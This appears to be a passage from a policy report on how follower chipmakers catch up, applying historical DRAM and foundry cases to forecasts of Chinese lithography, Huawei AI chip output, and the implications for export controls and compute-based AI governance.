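The AI Futures Project's product-level method assumes that China will need as long as ASML did. Let L be the year the leader reached a milestone and F the year the follower does. If the two match at milestone k, the date for a later milestone n is

F(n) = L(n) + (F(k) − L(k))

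The part in brackets is the follower's lag at the start. The method therefore assumes that the lag never changes, so it can't predict that a follower will catch up with a leader that keeps advancing.

The table applies it to three chipmakers. The DRAM dates come from a history by Linsu Kim, as reproduced by Ali and Park. Samsung's starting point is its 64K chip of 1983, which came four years after the leaders'. TSMC starts with its 40 nm process of 2009, two years after Intel's 45 nm process, and SMIC starts with its 65 nm process of 2009, four years after Intel's.

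| Follower and milestone | Leader's date | Date by the method | Actual date | Error of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 256K | 1982 | 1986 | 1984 | 2 years too late |
| Samsung, 1M | 1985 | 1989 | 1986 | 3 years too late |
| Samsung, 4M | late 1987 | late 1991 | early 1988 | over 3 years too late |
| Samsung, 16M | early 1990 | early 1994 | mid-1990 | 3.5 years too late |
| Samsung, 64M | late 1992 | late 1996 | late 1992 | 4 years too late |
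| Samsung, 256M | mid-1995 | mid-1999 | early 1995 | over 4 years too late |
| TSMC, 28 nm | 2009 | 2011 | 2011–12 | up to 1 year too early |
| TSMC, 20 nm | 2011 | 2013 | early 2014 | about 1 year too early |
| TSMC, 16 nm | 2014 | 2016 | third quarter of 2015 | up to 1 year too late |
| TSMC, 7 nm | 2019 | 2021 | 2018 | 3 years too late |
| SMIC, 28 nm | 2009 | 2013 | 2015 | 2 years too early |
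| SMIC, 14 nm | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 1 year too early |
| SMIC, 7 nm | 2019 | 2023 | 2021 to 2023 | up to 2 years too late |

The method fails badly for Samsung. The leaders took 13 years to get from 64K to 64M, and Samsung took nine. Some of Samsung's dates differ by up to about a year in other accounts, but the conclusion is the same.

Samsung gained time by developing more than one generation of memory chip at once. Shin traces the idea to Japanese firms, which had closed in on the American 1K chip just as the 4K came out, and on the 4K just as the 16K did. From 1976 they developed the 16K and 64K together. Samsung later did the same with the 4M and 16M, then worked on three generations at nearly the same time. A company that does this no longer has to follow the leader's intervals between generations, but it has to pay for several development programmes at once.

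TSMC's lag behind Intel stayed fairly steady until Intel fell behind schedule. A forecaster in 2012 who assumed a constant lag would have added two years to Intel's planned 2015 date for 10 nm and predicted 2017 for TSMC's 7 nm process. That is closer to the true date than the 2021 in the table, which is based on when Intel actually reached 10 nm. Assuming a constant lag works less well over a longer period. TSMC started in 1987 about two and a half generations behind, or six to seven and a half years at the pace of the time. A constant lag would have put its 180 nm process between 2005 and 2007, but TSMC had it by 2000.

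The method was most accurate for SMIC, with errors of two years or less in either direction. It failed for Samsung and TSMC, but SMIC also bought its machines abroad, so access to foreign equipment does not by itself make the method fail.

Machine builders will probably catch up more slowly than chipmakers, because a chipmaker can buy a machine whose faults earlier customers have already helped to fix, while a company that builds its own machines has to find the faults itself. Shin recounts that the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron saw a similar difference in nineteenth-century Europe, where latecomers were "slow to assimilate production of machine tools", but German blast furnaces soon surpassed English ones.

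The record in lithography is less clear. Nikon and Canon overtook the American makers within about a decade of the start of Japan's research programme in 1976. But they had American machines to study, domestic chipmakers willing to work with them, and much simpler machines to build. China also has machines to study, and its chipmakers are becoming willing to work with domestic toolmakers, but the machines it needs to build are much more complex. Many of the EUV technologies of the 1990s are public, though, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* points out.

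ASML's timetable is therefore a reasonable central estimate for China, but China could be faster. If it built EUV machines with the same speed advantage that Samsung had in DRAM, the AI Futures Project's product-level forecast would shrink from 12–14 years to 8–10, and commercial production would begin between 2033 and 2035.

### Ranking the indicators

The ranking below reflects how well each indicator separated followers that reached volume production from those that did not.

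| Rank | Indicator | Where it gave a true signal | Where it lagged or misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat orders | Weak sales exposed SMEE's 90 nm machine and the last American lithography machines | Samsung's market share rose only after it had nearly closed the technical gap |
| 2 | Production wafers run on domestic machines | None at 7 nm in China, so SMIC's chips did not mean independence | Appears years after the first prototype |
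| 3 | Yield | Japan's better chips in 1980 came before its lead in total sales | Outsiders' estimates for SMIC differ by a factor of two |
| 4 | Throughput | EUV reached 125 wafers an hour two years before production | Gave little warning before that |
| 5 | Hiring of experienced engineers | Samsung from 1983; China's EUV prototype | SMIC hired widely and stayed behind |
| 6 | Imports of machines | Korea's purchases surged from 1987 to 1989 | China bought modern machines for 20 years without catching up |
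| 7 | Best chip demonstrated | SMIC's mining chip came a year before its phone chip | Japanese firms showed new DRAMs first while Samsung took the market |
| 8 | Spending | Samsung outspent its rivals before overtaking them | China's state funds; Hyundai's first years |
| 9 | Patents | Japan's research programme of 1976 to 1980 | Lagged in Korea; misled about SMEE |
| 10 | Announcements | TSMC's 2012 plan for three-dimensional transistors | Intel's 10 nm dates; SMEE's 28 nm machine |

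Repeat orders are the most reliable indicator because a chipmaker that buys a second batch has already risked its own wafers on the machine. If SMIC orders more of Aishengna's immersion machines after testing the first few, that will be better evidence than the first delivery was. So far, the signs that chipmakers are adopting Chinese lithography machines are weak. According to CSIS, SMEE's largest share of the world market for any type of lithography machine is 4%, for i-line machines, an old type used to make older chips. A supply-chain executive told Nikkei Asia that most Chinese production lines still used ASML or Nikon machines.

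Published yields can give a much earlier warning. Hewlett-Packard's tests had shown by 1980 that Japanese memory chips were of higher quality, six years before Japan took the lead in total open-market sales. Chipmakers now guard their yields closely, which makes this indicator less reliable in practice.

Hiring is the best of the early indicators. *Latecomer Strategies*, a study of three Japanese and three Korean chipmakers, lists transferring technology through people among the methods that worked. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer moved to its struggling rival Hynix and introduced Samsung's mass-production system, which Shin considers crucial to Hynix's recovery. SMIC's record shows that hiring isn't enough when a company lacks customers to keep its production lines busy.

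Import figures need careful interpretation because export controls change who buys the equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that Chinese companies were aggressively buying immersion lithography machines that the rules ban only for certain named firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of revenue from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled at every toolmaker it studied. Counting only the restricted companies' purchases would therefore understate the equipment China can use.

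A first working chip usually comes years before useful output. Samsung's 64M chip worked in 1992, and the company planned volume production for 1995, according to Tech Monitor. When Samsung showed a 256M chip in 1994, the Los Angeles Times expected such chips to become a key component of computers around 2000.

Spending is informative when one company consistently invests more than its direct rivals. From 1987 to 1992 Samsung put about 40% of its chip revenue into plant and equipment, twice the industry average. National spending totals are less informative. In early 2026 SMIC's co-founder Wang Yangyuan and other Chinese executives complained that public money was going to too many competing projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top chip execs claim ASML alternative 'small, fragmented, and weak'*.

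Patents came too late to be useful for forecasting Korea's catch-up in DRAM. *Inter- and Intra-National Knowledge Diffusion and Technological Catch-up* (2004) found that Korean companies began patenting in DRAM in the early 1990s. By then, Samsung was about to take the lead in sales. The same study found that Taiwanese DRAM patents mostly cited Korean patents rather than those of the American and Japanese pioneers. Patents may therefore be a better indicator of whom a follower is learning from than of how close it is to catching up.

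Announcements are the least reliable because those who make them often benefit from exaggeration. In 2025 the city of Hangzhou presented an electron-beam machine with a line width of 8 nm, and Chinese media called it a way around export controls. The machine draws each circuit point by point, so it is far too slow for mass production. CSIS explains that local governments and companies use such news to compete for attention and money from Beijing.

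A lack of news about Chinese chipmaking has also become harder to interpret. In 2024 China's chip industry association advised its members to be careful when talking to foreigners, and the commerce ministry later put TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities, according to American Affairs. TechInsights' teardowns had corrected several false reports about SMIC. If the teardowns become rarer, outsiders will have to rely more on the weaker indicators.

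### Why some followers caught up

| Follower | Access to foreign machines | Leader's pace | Suppliers at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1976–86 | Open | American firms invested less, then left DRAM | Large; imports fell from 70–80% of equipment in 1976 to about 50% in 1980 | Overtook the US in memory |
| Korea, 1983–92 | Open | Japanese firms turned towards other chips | Very small; 97% of equipment imported in 1989 | Samsung overtook Japan's firms in DRAM |
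| Taiwan, 1987–2018 | Open | Intel needed five years for one generation | Relied on foreign toolmakers | TSMC overtook Intel |
| China, 2000–2019 | Mostly open | Leaders kept moving | Small; 97% of equipment spending went abroad in 2006 | Two generations behind |
| China, 2019–2026 | No EUV, limited immersion | TSMC slowed slightly | Growing, weakest in lithography | Three generations behind |

Access to foreign machines looks necessary for catching up, since every follower that succeeded had it, but it clearly isn't sufficient, because China also had it before 2019 and did not catch up. A large supplier base at home helped Japan, while Korea succeeded almost without one. Domestic suppliers matter far more once other countries restrict sales, so Korea's example is weak evidence about China after 2019.

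The leader slowed down or changed direction in all three successful cases. The change from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers helped Korea. Samsung switched early, during a slump when toolmakers offered discounts. Its new factories cost 1.2 times as much per wafer but were 1.8 times as productive, so each dollar bought 50% more output. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest DRAM makers, also chose a way of building memory cells that hurt their yields, and had to change it partway through development.

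In *Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership*, Lee and Malerba (2017) compare six industries, from steel to wine, and argue that leadership changes when a "window of opportunity" opens and the latecomer responds better than the leader. The window can be a new technology, a change in demand or a change in policy. This explanation fits much of the record in semiconductors. New generations of memory chips gave Japan and Korea technological windows, and the 1986 trade agreement opened a policy window for Korea by keeping prices up. Smartphones were a demand window for TSMC.

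Lee and Malerba also describe "aborted" catch-up, in which a latecomer gains ground and then stalls because it can't learn fast enough or lacks support from surrounding institutions. SMIC resembled this from 2009 to 2019, though it stayed the same distance behind the leaders instead of falling further back. Export controls have since cut SMIC off from a technology while creating new demand for Chinese toolmakers, so one policy can have opposite effects on different companies' chances of catching up.

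The theory is better at explaining the past than at predicting. A window is much easier to identify after someone has gone through it, and the theory doesn't give a date for the next one. Memory leadership changed in 1982 and 1993, which might have suggested another change around 2004, but Korea kept its lead. Lee and Malerba also measure catch-up mainly by market share. By that measure, SMIC is catching up with Samsung's foundry business, even though its technology is further behind than in 2019.

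The leader's pace matters as much as the follower's, and it has slowed a little since 2020. TSMC took about six years to get from 5 nm to 2 nm, or three years per generation, up from the usual two. SMIC has slowed more, so the gap has grown.

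## What the record implies for compute-based AI governance

Compute governance steers or limits AI development through the chips it needs. Governments that restrict or track advanced AI chips assume that only a few companies will be able to make them, so this approach always involves a forecast about catching up, even if nobody writes it down. The assumption looks safe for the next few years, because Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Whether that is long enough depends mainly on when advanced AI arrives, and forecasters' estimates of that differ by about twenty years.

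### Why AI policy depends on a few chipmakers

People can copy code and data almost for free, and researchers can move to another country. But training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of AI chips, which someone has to make, ship, house and power. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors with lithography machines that only ASML sells, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory. A few governments can regulate all of these companies.

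Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms and electricity, so the American lead in AI rests on computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, so a shortage of chips hurts more each year.

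The Chip Security Act, which Congress is negotiating as part of the annual defence bill, would require exported AI chips to come with some means of detecting illegal diversion, such as a signal that verifies the chip's location or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections give a smuggler time to move the chips, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice.

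An international agreement to limit large training runs would also need a count of the world's AI chips. Inspectors could start from the sales records of a few companies as long as nearly every advanced chip passes through those companies. If China had a complete supply chain of its own, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese declarations or get access to Chinese factories.

Export controls can preserve an American lead as long as China's chip output stays small compared with Nvidia's. But monitoring and treaties work only if the absolute number of untracked chips stays small, because a million of them could train a dangerous model even if Nvidia had sold a hundred million elsewhere.

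### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. McGuire collected forecasts of Chinese production for 2025 and added two scenarios. The median scenario is at the top of the published range, and the deliberately aggressive one is twice that. The last row comes from a September 2026 report by the research group Epoch AI. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises that report.

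| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | at most 200,000 | – | – |
| SemiAnalysis, 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 | – | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | – | – |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Epoch AI, later estimate | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |

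If Epoch AI is right, the Commerce Department's figure was too low by a factor of four. Although McGuire published the two scenarios in December 2025, the median case was still half the later estimate for that year.

Part of the difference probably comes from what each figure counts. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC had made nearly three million of these processors in 2023 and 2024 without knowing they were for Huawei, which had ordered them through another company. Chinese firms had also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory before American restrictions took effect. The Commerce Department may therefore have been roughly right about what Chinese factories could make from Chinese parts, but wrong about how many finished chips Huawei would have.

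The forecasts did better on how much computing power Huawei would produce relative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce about 880,000 "H100-equivalents", each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and Nvidia will produce 23 million. Huawei's output would then be 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. McGuire's median case implied under 3% and the high case about 4%. Nvidia's lead is so large that doubling or halving the estimate of Huawei's output would hardly affect the argument for or against export controls.

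McGuire also noted that Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, would be weaker than its predecessor, and suggested that Chinese factories were struggling to make the older design. Epoch AI similarly says that Huawei shrank each processor die (the piece of silicon) from about 665 to 400 mm², most likely because more of the dies now come from SMIC, where large ones have low yields.

### Memory is the tighter limit for now

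An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so the best chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM dies. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The stockpile should run out during the year.

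Epoch AI also estimated what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone. It splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors, the amount of usable memory each company gets and the computing power it pairs with each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200 times

2028: 11 × 9 = about 100 times

The memory gap shrinks quickly because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding. SemiAnalysis expects its HBM production to reach 100,000 wafer starts a month in 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. The gap in processor performance grows because Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. So by 2028, SMIC's manufacturing process will hold Huawei back more than it does now, and lithography will matter more.

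Huawei would then produce about a million H100-equivalents a year, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of its 2026 output. If training a dangerous AI system takes no more than the computing power available in 2026, a treaty could no longer rely on Western sales records after about 2030, even if China still had no EUV machine.

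### What satellites can check

Outsiders can test estimates of chip output against the data centres that house the chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment, calculated how much heat it could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw. They inferred from Huawei's past sales which chips were probably in the racks.

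Three of the four completed AI buildings appeared to be running, judging partly by the motion blur of their cooling fans in the images. Cottier and Bye estimate that they hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. This comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, but two others are probably as large or slightly larger. One campus with over 100,000 chips is hard to reconcile with a national output of 200,000 in 2025, even allowing for chips from other years. This supports the higher estimates of output, although the comparison is partly circular because it uses Epoch AI's own sales figures.

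The method is promising for a treaty but too imprecise to work alone. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a factor of almost four. If an agreement capped each site at 100,000, nobody could tell from these images whether Huawei had complied, so inspectors would still have to go inside.

The images can also be used to test forecasts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, with a date for each new building. If construction runs behind or ahead of these dates, outsiders will be able to see it within months.

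### What twenty Chinese machines could make

Aishengna's plan for about 20 immersion machines in 2027 is the nearest test of whether Chinese lithography will matter to AI. Suppose each machine exposes 100 wafers an hour and prints 70% of the time, in a 30-day month of 720 hours:

20 × 100 × 720 × 0.7 = 1,008,000 exposures a month

These machines could process 28,800 wafers if each wafer needs 35 exposures on them. The figure of 35 is an assumption, close to ASML's estimate of 34 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip made without EUV. If each wafer needs 60 steps, as Patel and colleagues assumed for SMIC, the machines could process only 16,800.

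The number of AI chips also depends on yield. About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on a standard wafer, and each Ascend 950 uses two of them. The table assumes that every wafer goes to these chips and that no chips fail after the wafers are finished.

| Wafers an hour per machine | Exposures per wafer | Wafers a month | Yield | Ascend 950 processors a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 28,800 | 50% | 1,030,000 |
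| 100 | 35 | 28,800 | 25% | 515,000 |
| 50 | 35 | 14,400 | 50% | 515,000 |
| 50 | 35 | 14,400 | 25% | 257,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 16,800 | 50% | 601,000 |
| 50 | 60 | 8,400 | 25% | 150,000 |

Every row has 20 machines, but the highest output is nearly seven times the lowest. A policymaker can therefore learn very little about how many AI chips China can make from a count of machines or from news that the first one exists. If the machines can't align repeated exposures accurately enough for 7 nm, China can't make any AI chips with them.

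Even the worst row comes to 1.8 million processors a year, more than Huawei's estimated output of all AI chips in 2026. The best row comes to 12.4 million. At half an H100 each, that is 6.2 million H100-equivalents, about six times what Chinese HBM could support in 2028. So memory would limit Huawei's output long before 20 good machines did. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* similarly calculated that 20,000 wafers a month were enough for millions of Ascend dies, and put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. The 45,000 figure is high compared with other estimates, and phone processors and other Chinese AI chips also need those wafers.

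China might therefore gain more AI chips by sending some of the new machines to CXMT, one of the planned recipients, than by sending them all to SMIC. An analyst who followed only SMIC's processor output would miss this.

### When China gets EUV and when advanced AI arrives

In 2026 the AI Futures Project published forecasts for both Chinese EUV production at commercial scale and AI able to replace the best human AI researchers. Its base rates put the EUV date in 2037 to 2044. In November its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said that such AI would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading lab.

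The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median estimate was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

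The two groups disagree, even though they forecast different milestones. The November update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would easily satisfy the institute's definition. The panel also answered in April and May, so it hadn't seen the progress of the following six months.

The table pairs these dates with two forecasts for Chinese EUV, one from base rates and one that assumes China catches up as fast as Samsung did in memory chips.

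| Chinese EUV at commercial scale | Advanced AI | Which comes first | What matters most for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 to 2044 | 2027 | AI, by 10 to 17 years | Chips China already has, imports or smuggles in |
| 2033 to 2035 | 2027 | AI, by 6 to 8 years | The same |
| 2037 to 2044 | 2047 to 2050 | EUV, by 3 to 13 years | An agreement that still works when China makes its own advanced chips |
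| 2033 to 2035 | 2047 to 2050 | EUV, by 12 to 17 years | The same, and sooner |

If advanced AI arrives in 2027, it makes no difference whether China gets EUV in 2033 or 2044, and policymakers should worry about exports and smuggling now. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. That would also be more than three times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026.

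A delay of months also matters for chip security rules. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the government up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. If Congress passes it around the end of 2026, the requirement might not apply until the end of 2027, after the AI Futures Project's most likely date for AI that can replace the best researchers.

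If advanced AI arrives around 2050, export controls will probably have lost most of their power by then. Controls could still delay China for a decade, but a policy that depended on them permanently would fail. Any speedup they caused in Chinese toolmaking would also do more harm, because China would have time to benefit from it.

Exactly when China masters EUV matters most if advanced AI arrives in the 2030s or early 2040s. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China will remain well behind through 2027 but could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters EUV while American data centres run short of electricity. Mastering EUV soon after 2030 would be much earlier than the base rates suggest.

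A policymaker can combine the two forecasts instead of choosing a pair. Suppose they give advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2042 and 30% later. They think the chance that China still lacks commercial EUV when it arrives is 95%, 50% and 10% in those three cases. The overall chance that the bottleneck holds is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.605

If faster Chinese progress cuts the three chances to 90%, 25% and 5%, the result falls to about 52%. If China's progress stays the same but the chances for AI become 30%, 20% and 50%, the result falls to about 44%. These inputs are invented, but they show why better AI forecasts may be more useful for chip policy than better lithography forecasts, because experts' dates for advanced AI are much further apart.

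### What could move the dates

The AI Futures Project's two forecasts also affect each other. By using base rates, it assumes that engineers will work about as fast as ASML's did, which would be a poor assumption if AI could replace the best researchers from 2027. AI could improve simulations, operate automated laboratories and get more information from each experiment.

Suppose that at the start of 2028 China has ten years of work left at ASML's pace, half of it in software, simulation and design and half in physical tests. If AI makes the first half five times faster but doesn't speed up the tests, the work takes 1 + 5 = 6 years and finishes in early 2034. If AI also doubles the speed of the tests, the work takes 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 years and finishes in mid-2031. A large speed-up therefore requires faster physical work, which is where ASML lost most of its time.

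Chinese engineers would need access to this AI, and a shortage of chips would limit how much of it they could run. Western toolmakers and chipmakers could use it too, so the gap might persist even if China reached EUV much sooner.

More efficient algorithms can weaken chip controls without any progress in lithography. Suppose that a leader trains a model and a follower has only 1/R as much computing power. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for that model by a factor of e each year, and the follower's own supply grows by a factor of g, the follower can match the model after

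log R / log (e × g) years

With R = 25, roughly Nvidia's current advantage over Huawei, and e = 2, a follower whose supply doesn't grow needs 4.6 years. If its supply also doubles every year, it needs 2.3 years. These growth rates are illustrative, and the leader will have trained better models by then. But a 25-fold advantage in chips may amount to a lead of only a few years. A treaty that limits the computing power used for training has to lower that limit over time, or it will permit more and more capable models.

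A shortage of chips may encourage developers to use compute more efficiently. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, an analysis by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes growing adoption of compute-efficient open models and says that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and train new ones. These changes could eventually shift the centre of AI development towards China. But anyone can use published methods, so companies with more chips benefit too.

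The MATCH Act could change China's current output and its progress in lithography. It would ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they refused, Washington could apply its own rules to their companies' machines.

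A servicing ban would work faster than any sales ban, because China makes all its most advanced chips on machines it has already installed. If a lack of spare parts cut the share of time these machines spend printing from 70% to 50%, their output would fall by 29%. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have been preparing by hiring third-party engineers and buying parts on the grey market, so the effect would probably be smaller at first.

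If Chinese chipmakers can't maintain their ASML machines, China's development of its own machines could speed up or slow down. The chipmakers would have a strong reason to help Aishengna improve its machines, but they would also have fewer working production lines on which to test them and less money from selling advanced chips.

It is not yet clear whether the MATCH Act will pass. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and the Dutch government has promised to do everything in its power to stop the act. Lawmakers have tied it to the annual defence bill, but *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that Democratic senator Ruben Gallego thinks it is too broad and may have to wait. A forecast of Chinese chip output in 2028 should therefore come in two versions, one with the act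 and one without.

### Is the time worth buying?

Export controls can be worthwhile even if they eventually stop working. If the most dangerous years of AI development come soon, even a five-year delay could cover most of them. Companies and governments could use that time to learn how to control powerful AI systems or to negotiate limits while the United States still has something to offer. China's small share of computing power in 2026 suggests that controls are providing such a delay, at least for AI chips.

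But if American companies use the delay only to build more powerful systems faster, the controls might preserve an American lead without making anyone safer. McGuire's argument is mainly about keeping that lead, so someone whose main concern is AI safety needs another reason to accept it.

Critics reply that controls make China self-reliant sooner. ASML has called the MATCH Act a bad idea and says a blockade would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (凤凰网, a Chinese news site, 2026). ASML has an interest in saying this because it earns about a fifth of its revenue in China, but controls did give Chinese toolmakers customers they had lacked.

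The House Select Committee on the CCP, which wants much tighter controls, answers that China's goals won't change. Beijing set its targets for domestic lithography machines in 2015, before the broad restrictions. China still spent $38 billion on products and services from five foreign toolmakers in 2024.

The committee is probably right about government effort, and most of the gain in customers has already happened. Since the end of 2025, Chinese factories adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers. Lifting the controls now would therefore probably not make China dependent again, and tightening them would probably speed up its toolmakers less than the first restrictions did. The main exception is immersion lithography, where many Chinese factories can still buy ASML's older models and have less reason to help a domestic supplier.

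### A policy for an uncertain date

Since nobody can reliably forecast when China will catch up, a sensible policy would respond to events instead of a fixed year. Tom's Hardware suggests three that would show real progress: production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published throughput and yield, delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027, and a first wafer exposed by the EUV prototype. Repeat orders and Chinese HBM output should also be on the list. Governments could agree in advance what each event would trigger, such as a review of the controls or talks on inspecting Chinese factories.

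Governments should be most cautious about decisions they can't reverse. A government can lift an export ban later, but it can't recall chips that have already been sold. If it wants to allow some sales, it can license small quantities and reconsider each year. Bans can also have lasting effects, because a Chinese toolmaker that gains customers during a ban may keep them after it ends. A government should therefore be surer of the benefit before banning something that Chinese companies are close to making themselves.

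Some measures are useful whichever pair of dates turns out to be right. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for "know your customer" rules, which would require sellers of computing power to check who is using it. The rules would also help the US government see how its export controls are evaded. Those controls stop Chinese companies from owning advanced American chips but let them rent the same chips through the cloud. Better records would help enforce the controls if AI arrives soon, and would provide a starting count for a later treaty.

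That treaty's negotiators should not assume that TSMC and Nvidia will always make nearly all the chips that matter. They could include Chinese chip and memory factories from the beginning, while those factories are few and produce little. China would have little reason to accept inspections of only its own factories, so American, Taiwanese and Korean factories would probably have to accept inspections too.
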